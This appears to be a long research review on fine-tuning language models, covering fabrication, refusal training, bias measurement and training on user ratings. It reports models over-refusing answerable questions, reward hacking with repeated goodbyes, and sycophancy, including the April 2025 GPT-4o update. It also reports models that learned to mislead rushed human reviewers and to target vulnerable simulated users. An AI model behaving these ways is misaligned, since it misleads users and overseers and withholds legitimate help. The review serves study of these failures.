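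If unfamiliar facts in the training answers cause fabrication, a developer can leave them out. Making the answers more accurate may not help on its own. *FLAME* (2024) compared biographies that a model wrote unaided with more accurate ones that it wrote after looking up documents, and found that fine-tuning on the more accurate ones made the model less factual. The looked-up details were true, but the model could not have produced them from memory.

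*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to make training answers match a model's knowledge, using 3,468 conversation openings and a base version of Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. In Evidence Rewrite, the model drafts its own answer, an automatic checker compares each claim with Wikipedia, and another model rewrites the answer using only the supported claims. In Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits the original human answer into claims and writes five questions about each, and the small model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. If too little remains, the rewritten answer is a refusal.

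They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Training answers | Requests declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
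| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but it also removed half of the supported ones and declined half the requests. FActScore, a common summary measure, overstates the improvement. It rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but about 50 of those 76 points came from refusals, which Becker and colleagues count as fully supported. They acknowledge that the score rose because the model became more cautious, not more knowledgeable. The trade-off was better on a broader set of 500 subjects, where unsupported claims fell by about half and supported claims by about a quarter.

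Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the number of refusals fixed. The share of claims in the biographies that had support was 51.8% when all the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were, so partial filtering gained almost nothing. The model trained only on known claims also declined 214 requests, compared with 4 for the model trained only on unknown claims. Training a model on answers that go beyond its knowledge seems to weaken what it learns from refusals about when to decline.

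A test with invented concepts more closely resembles the problem of nonexistent court cases. The model trained on Recall Rewrite declined 66% of the questions about invented concepts, compared with 44% after standard fine-tuning. Judging by the published scores, it also declined more of the answerable questions, about 27% compared with 12%.

Filtering can also be too strict. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall accuracy, 43.6%, by training on facts classed as "maybe known" to the model. Training on "highly known" facts gave 40.5%, because the model then did worse on facts classed as less well known.

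### Training a model to decline

Some early work changed what the training rewarded and left the facts in the training data unchanged. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) sampled several answers to each biography request or medical question, ranked them by an automatic estimate of their truthfulness, and used the rankings for preference training. This can make a model favour its more accurate answers, but it does not by itself teach the model when not to answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) addressed that by training models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to express uncertainty about questions beyond their knowledge.

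Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model declined 41% of test questions. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training past that point no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. The change removed both the new facts and the practice of answering without knowledge, so the experiment can't show which of the two had reduced accuracy.

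Reinforcement learning lets a developer set the score for a refusal directly. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a right answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. These are the scores Kalai and colleagues proposed for a confidence threshold of 0.5.

For each question, the method samples a group of answers and scores each one relative to the group's average. Suppose the group has one refusal and one wrong answer. If training rewards only right answers, both get the same score, so training favors neither. Under the three-way reward, the refusal scores higher, so the model becomes more likely to decline. If most answers in the group are right, a refusal scores below average and becomes less likely.

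Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on held-out questions from that set and on three other sets. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as percentages of all questions. The last three columns show results when the model also received documents from a search.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Declined, with documents |
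|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| Their version of R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model answered without documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 53% to about 21% and reduced right answers by only about one per 100 questions. This is the strongest evidence here that fine-tuning can reduce fabrication, because the model did not simply answer fewer questions of every kind. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, the most obvious approach, eliminated refusals and raised wrong answers to 75%.

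The result was less favourable for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Without documents, its wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, but its right answers also fell, from 23% to 19%. In the hardest set, it declined to answer 91% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

The size of the reward for declining to answer affects how often a model is right or wrong. On one question set with documents, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced the Llama model's wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also reduced right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. The model therefore lost more right answers than it avoided wrong ones. That may well be worthwhile in a legal brief, but it depends on how much worse a fabrication is than a missing answer.

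A fixed reward can also fail altogether. According to *KARL* (2026), many groups early in training contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing always scores higher. If the model starts refusing every time, all the responses in a group get the same score and it can no longer learn to answer. Wei and colleagues' Llama model avoided this collapse, but an operator would need to watch for it.

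Training a model to decline questions may also make it decline ones it could answer in other tasks. Wei and colleagues tested their Llama models on primary-school maths problems, which were unlike the training questions. The R-Tuning model declined 91% of them and got 2% right, while the model without this training got 83% right. The model trained with the three-way reward got 85% right and declined 3%.

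*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports on training that rewarded models for answering "I don't know" to maths problems with no answer. On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 8% to 85%, while its accuracy on a standard set of answerable problems stayed at 72%. The refusal rate of a smaller maths model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose only from 0% to 4%. The training may therefore need a model that can already distinguish, to some extent, the problems it can solve from those it can't.

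### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer and say how likely it is to be right, which lets a user or a piece of software decide what to do with doubtful answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains for this with a method called RLCR. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer at the same confidence costs 0.81.

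If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when it states its confidence q as p. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the reward favors accuracy as well as stating confidence correctly.

A reward that encourages honest confidence can still lead a model to give wrong answers. This can happen if the penalty is instead the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right then expects a reward of about −0.31, but it can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested both penalties on a toy task in which the model chose among options with uncertain payoffs. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty was perfectly calibrated but got no answers right, while the one trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time and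 its stated confidence was off by only about 0.02 on average.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval for new facts

Document retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it cannot cause forgetting. Becker and colleagues say that retrieval or further pre-training works better than supervised fine-tuning for adding new facts, citing an earlier comparison by Ovadia and colleagues.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, retrieval also did better than fine-tuning. Giving documents to the untrained Qwen model raised its right answers from 23% to 39% and cut its wrong answers from 61% to 47%. With supervised fine-tuning and no documents, 21% of answers were right and 79% were wrong. But the documents came from searches about the test questions, whereas the fine-tuning used other questions, so the two approaches did not supply the same facts. A fair comparison would use the same documents for both.

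Kaplan and colleagues report that their model learned about 95% of the new facts, but they tested it on the same questions it was trained on. A model can memorise the answer to a particular question without being able to use the fact in a different one, so this result is also inconclusive.

Further pre-training can also damage a model's recall of facts it already knew. Dang and colleagues found this when they continued pre-training on questions and answers about new people, and more weight updates did more damage. In their largest run, accuracy on known birth years was 13% after pre-training on new people's birth years, compared with 82% after pre-training on known ones. Ordinary documents might do less harm than these short, repetitive questions.

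A model that retrieves documents can still misread them or find ones that are wrong. Documents supplied some missing facts, raising the untrained Llama model's right answers from 32% to 38%, but wrong answers stayed at about 54% because the model declined fewer questions. Adding the three-way reward reduced wrong answers to 19%, with 44% right and 37% declined, so the two methods worked better together than either did alone.

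## Training experiments on biased outputs

Fine-tuning can stop a language model from stating prejudices without making it treat people equally. Researchers therefore distinguish overt bias, which appears when someone asks the model directly about a group, from covert or implicit bias, which appears only in how the model responds to different people or sorts words. A similar concern arose earlier with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined embeddings after developers had tried to remove gender from them. They found that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together and that a simple classifier could recover the stereotypes.

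### How researchers test for bias

The most direct test of bias is a paired comparison, like the one between Thomas's and Julia's CVs. DiscrimEval, for example, consists of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in which only the description of the person varies.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, uses multiple-choice questions, some of which lack the information needed to answer. If a question mentions a man and a woman at a meeting and asks which one was the secretary, the right answer is that there is not enough information. Choosing the woman counts as a stereotyped answer.

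Association tests are less direct. The model receives a list of words and assigns each to one of two groups, such as "girl" or "boy". For school subjects, the score is

(share of humanities words given to "girl") + (share of science words given to "boy") − 1.

In an example from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy". This gave a score of 0.43, where 0 means no stereotyping and 1 means complete stereotyping.

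These tests can give different results for the same model. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions and showed little difference between groups on 70 yes-or-no decisions. Yet when Bai and colleagues gave word association tests to GPT-4 and seven other models, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make relative decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions but did not refuse any of the word association tests.

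All eight models had already been trained on human feedback, so the study shows that bias remained after such training, but not whether the training reduced it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the association test with models that reason before answering and, as its title indicates, found less bias in some cases.

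The gap between direct and indirect tests also appears in bias against transgender people, and in Spanish as well as English. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in both languages. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" in both languages.

### Dialect prejudice before and after human feedback

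In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English, so that a tweet beginning "I be so happy" was matched with one beginning "I am so happy". They placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". No prompt mentioned race. They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect.

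Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people, including those from the 1930s. The models linked speakers of African American English less with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or psychologist, and more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of Standardized American English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standardized American English.

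Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and texts containing random noise to test whether models penalise any non-standard writing. They concluded that such a penalty did not adequately explain the results.

To see what training on human feedback changes, they compared GPT-3, which did not have this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

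| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The first figure comes from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The *Nature* version omits the minus sign, which does not fit its own test statistic.)

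Overt stereotypes became much more favourable while covert ones hardly changed, so the gap between them more than doubled. This is decent evidence that the training hid the prejudice without removing it, but weak evidence that it made the prejudice worse. Covert stereotypes were slightly stronger in GPT-3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine prompts per condition, the test could easily have missed a moderate change. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

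Hofmann and colleagues plausibly suggest that the failure occurred because common datasets for human-feedback training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If so, a developer could try adding such examples.

### When a model stops treating a word as racial

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a cleaner comparison by testing Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that makes a model helpful and safe. In 9,232 prompts, they asked the model either to say whether it agreed with a stereotype or to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". In the matching task, an unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word half the time.

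| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Matched "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment therefore reduced overt bias and increased implicit bias. But when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time, a moderate bias in the opposite direction. When they made clear that the words meant colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as for the plain words. The aligned model apparently treated "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial stereotypes had no effect.

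Measurements inside a smaller Llama 3 model support this reading. The researchers copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The aligned version leaned towards colour, while the unaligned version was nearly balanced between the two.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. They therefore include linking the colour black with a revolver, though one could object that this isn't racial bias. Their standard is defensible for text that people will read, but it makes the 91.4% figure a poor guide to hiring, where a model processes names like DeShawn rather than isolated colour words. Dialect is a more worrying case because real applicants write in dialect.

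Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on only 431 examples that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, with answers that treated the words as referring to race. They got the best results by training small additions to the early layers of the network.

| Layers trained | Implicit bias | Agreed with stereotypes | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
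| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Fine-tuning succeeded here even though the BBQ questions were not in the training set and used a different format. The early-layer version left more questions unanswered, but too few to explain the 20-point fall. Training all the layers cut agreement with stereotypes to 0.5%, but 16.8% of responses then gave no clear answer. The fix covers only one pair of words and one racial comparison, and Sun and colleagues warn that making a model more aware of race could have side effects in tasks they did not test.

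### Training on matched pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation aims to reduce bias more broadly by adding copies of training sentences with the group mentioned changed, for example from "he" to "she". Crude swaps can produce unrealistic text and make the model worse at language modelling. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large model to write richer context around each swap and discards examples on which the model being trained has high uncertainty. The paper reports less bias on gender benchmarks with no loss in language modelling performance.

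Reinforcement learning is harder to correct, because the reward can favour different answers for different groups. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote 2,582 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described a black or white person, or a woman or man. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations with no mention of people. This model treated groups alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model's answers but increased its bias, even though the training used only requests for which the person's group should not matter.

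The reward model was at least part of the cause. It scored an identical answer higher in 69% of comparisons when the request described a white person instead of a black person, and in 74% when it described a man instead of a woman. This bonus would not affect training if it were the same for every answer, because training compares only answers to the same request. But the bonus varied. Answers written for white people gained 0.33 points from being scored under the "white" request, while answers written for black people gained 0.15. Half of that difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching an answer to the person's race. For gender, the matching bonus is about 0.15 points. Training reinforces this matching, so the model learns to answer the two groups differently.

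To counteract this, Demir and colleagues compared answers for both groups under the same request. Let x be a request about a woman, y an answer to it, and y′ an answer to the same request about a man. Let τ(y′) be that second answer with its gender words swapped, so that it refers to a woman. With r as the reward, the gap is

δ = E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))],

where E is the average over many answers. A second gap, δ′, makes the same comparison under the request about a man. The training penalises ½δ² + ½δ′², which is zero if the answers written for men would serve women equally well, and vice versa.

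The penalised model reached about the same response quality as the ordinary one and had the highest scores for equal treatment in open-ended answers. In a run that also included requests where the group does matter, such as some health questions, the penalised model maintained the quality of those answers, while ordinary training lowered it. Demir and colleagues report that every method they tried slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. A heavier penalty further reduced the gap on DiscrimEval but lowered response quality and scores for equal treatment in open-ended answers.

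A simpler method, which averaged the rewards from both requests, reduced stereotypes but overcorrected, adding paragraphs of unrequested commentary about the person's group. Another method made the model's next-token probabilities similar for both requests. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers, so an operator who used only the short tests would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

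The open-ended scores have their own weakness, because the three language models that graded each answer did not see the one given to the other person and had to predict it. Demir and colleagues also limited the benchmarks to the groups in their training data, so they can't say whether the correction would help older applicants or people with disabilities.

### Whether a correction survives the next update

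An operator who fine-tunes a model periodically needs bias corrections to last. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias in a model, then fine-tuned it for four tasks, including hate-speech detection and guessing occupations from short biographies, without further correction. It found that the benefit could carry over. But Steed and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce it afterwards, and that bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the final disparities. If they are right, an operator should worry more about the records used in the latest update than about the starting model.

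Past hiring records can carry discrimination into a model update, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 men and 500 women applied to a company, and 200 of each were qualified. Recruiters hired 80% of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women, and nobody else. A model that learns these records well will predict an 80% chance of being hired for a qualified man and 40% for a qualified woman. If the company then interviews only applicants with a predicted chance above 60%, it will interview all the qualified men and none of the qualified women, a wider gap than in the recruiters' own decisions.

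Checking the model against the records makes the problem worse, because an operator who releases the version that agrees with more of the past decisions would choose the discriminatory one. It agrees with 88% of them, while a model that recommends every qualified applicant agrees with 84%.

Removing gender from the records doesn't remove the bias if something else in the CV is correlated with gender. Suppose 60% of the qualified women and 10% of the qualified men have had a career break, and the recruiters considered only gender. Among qualified applicants, 46% of those with a break got the job, compared with 68% of those without one. At the same 60% threshold, the new model recommends only qualified applicants without a break, who make up 90% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women. Changing Thomas to Julia on a CV has no effect, so the model passes the paired-name test, and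 the bias is visible only in the rates for each group. If the company follows the model's recommendations, nobody with a career break will be listed as hired in the next set of records.

More records of the same kind can't correct this, because the error is in the decisions that the model learns to copy. The company would need a different measure of who was qualified, such as scores on anonymous work samples.

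### Changes outside the purpose of an update

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even training on ordinary, harmless instructions could make chatbots more willing to answer dangerous requests. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The insecure code alone can't explain this broad effect, because it did not appear when the training requests said the code was for a security class.

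Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning varies considerably between questions. They tried different learning schedules but found no convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it would do on that question afterward. This might eventually help an operator decide what to test, but the operator would still need to test the updated model.

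A company that updates its hiring model with new job descriptions should therefore test more than the model's knowledge of those jobs. It should repeat the name and dialect comparisons, read open-ended answers as well as yes-or-no decisions, and check recommendation rates for each group, including groups unrelated to the update. It should also compare the old and new versions question by question, because the average can stay the same while a few answers become much worse.

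## Training on people's ratings and on data from live use

Operators who want to correct a model with real-world data often start with user feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, accepted edits and complaints typed into the chat. This feedback is inexpensive to collect and comes from the situations the model faces in use. But it reflects what users thought of an output, and users who believe a fabrication have no reason to complain about it.

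### From a reaction to a changed model

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned those hearts into a training reward. They labelled each of a million responses 1 if it had a heart and 0 if not, and trained a small model to predict the chance of a heart. They then had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write four responses to each prompt, and trained it towards the one with the highest predicted chance. For other prompts, they used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements.

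Errors enter early in this chain. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, so the label 0 covers responses that users hated, liked without saying so, or never finished reading. Hearts also cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a chat. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, and filtering the data to address this problem barely helped.

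Meta tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The heavily weighted model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had not finished. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

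The heart predictor worked well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its forecasts and the actual changes in hearts across ten earlier models. But hearts mostly measure a cheerful tone. The experiment didn't count false statements, so it can't show whether fabrication rose or fell, and it gives no reason to expect more hearts to mean fewer fabrications.

### Errors that raters miss

Paid raters might do better than users because they have instructions and don't depend on the answer, but they can push a model towards guessing, much like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 outputs while another group gave the same outputs an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

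To test whether tone hides errors, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the results, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive outputs. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more.

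Hosking and colleagues concede that their checks are not a strictly unbiased standard. Still, the result is a serious problem for preference training, because a model could earn better ratings by stating the same false claim more confidently. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. This evidence comes from only one model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

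### Whether raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether ratings could have taught this, they took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted the equation

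P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if response A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

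Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred an answer that corrected the misconception to a persuasive one that agreed with it, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the test tough by picking each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

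Training on such scores had mixed effects. Two forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that training began. When the researchers instead picked the best-scoring of up to 32 answers, two forms declined. Ratings therefore seem to be one of several causes of sycophancy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how even a slight bias among raters can matter, tracing it from their comparisons into the reward and then into the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result: the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing answers earn higher rewards than the starting model's other answers.

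Training on people's ratings can make a model more or less likely to agree with a user's false claim, depending on whether raters prefer agreement or correction. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. A reward model that matches these ratings scores agreement ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than correction. If λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, full training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/λ). With λ = 1, the model ends up agreeing 34% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it agrees 76% of the time. If raters instead preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, training with λ = 0.1 would reduce agreement to about 5%.

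Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether raters prefer agreeable responses in three public datasets. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On test items, the model matched people's judgements about 92% of the time. Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. The user was often right, and in those cases agreeing was appropriate.

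For false claims about morals or relationships, raters' preferences differed between the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries, it lost 2.3 points more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say human feedback teaches flattery because people like agreement. That seems right for ratings as a whole. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly for these false claims than for any kind of valid claim the paper lists, so a developer who trains on their votes without checking them risks teaching a model to agree with such claims.

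Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem. In the same study, a small Llama model trained under grading rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately 3 points more often than one trained under rules that played down those values. The researchers chose values likely to produce this effect, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary grading rules.

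### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Preference training can also make human review worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model they were judging.

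For the question task, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a general reward based on Chatbot Arena votes.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
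| Catch rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | down 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the catch rates only on questions that both versions got wrong. With the specific reward, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and passed evaluators' tests more often, even when the programs were wrong. The programming result is less surprising given that the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few easy tests, and because it agreed with evaluators' judgements almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other.

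The study used 7-billion-parameter models and gave reviewers three minutes, which is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. A reviewer with an hour might catch far more errors. But many real reviewers are also in a hurry, and the study is evidence that fine-tuning and human review are not independent safeguards, because training a model on hurried approvals tends to leave the errors that a hurried reviewer will approve.

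Training on user approval can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, this doesn't show how often it happens in practice, but it does show why an average across all users could look fine while a few get terrible advice.

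### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI described the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

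Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet the release process included no test for it. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in siding with the users over the testers.

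The favourable user test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the company had added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter from their clicks will also do well in the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

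In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it was more careful, giving an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so this case alone doesn't establish how much of the shift was due to that reward, though the explanation is plausible and the research on ratings supports it.

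OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user tests look good. It had previously used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress. The commitment to block releases may be the most important of these changes for fabrication. Whether it works depends on how bad a result must be for OpenAI to stop a release, and the post gives no threshold.

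Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix. OpenAI's first post promised more personalisation as one remedy, but later evidence complicates this. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Letting users choose a blunter tone may be harmless or even helpful, but giving the model more information about the user could increase sycophancy. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

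### Learning from what users write

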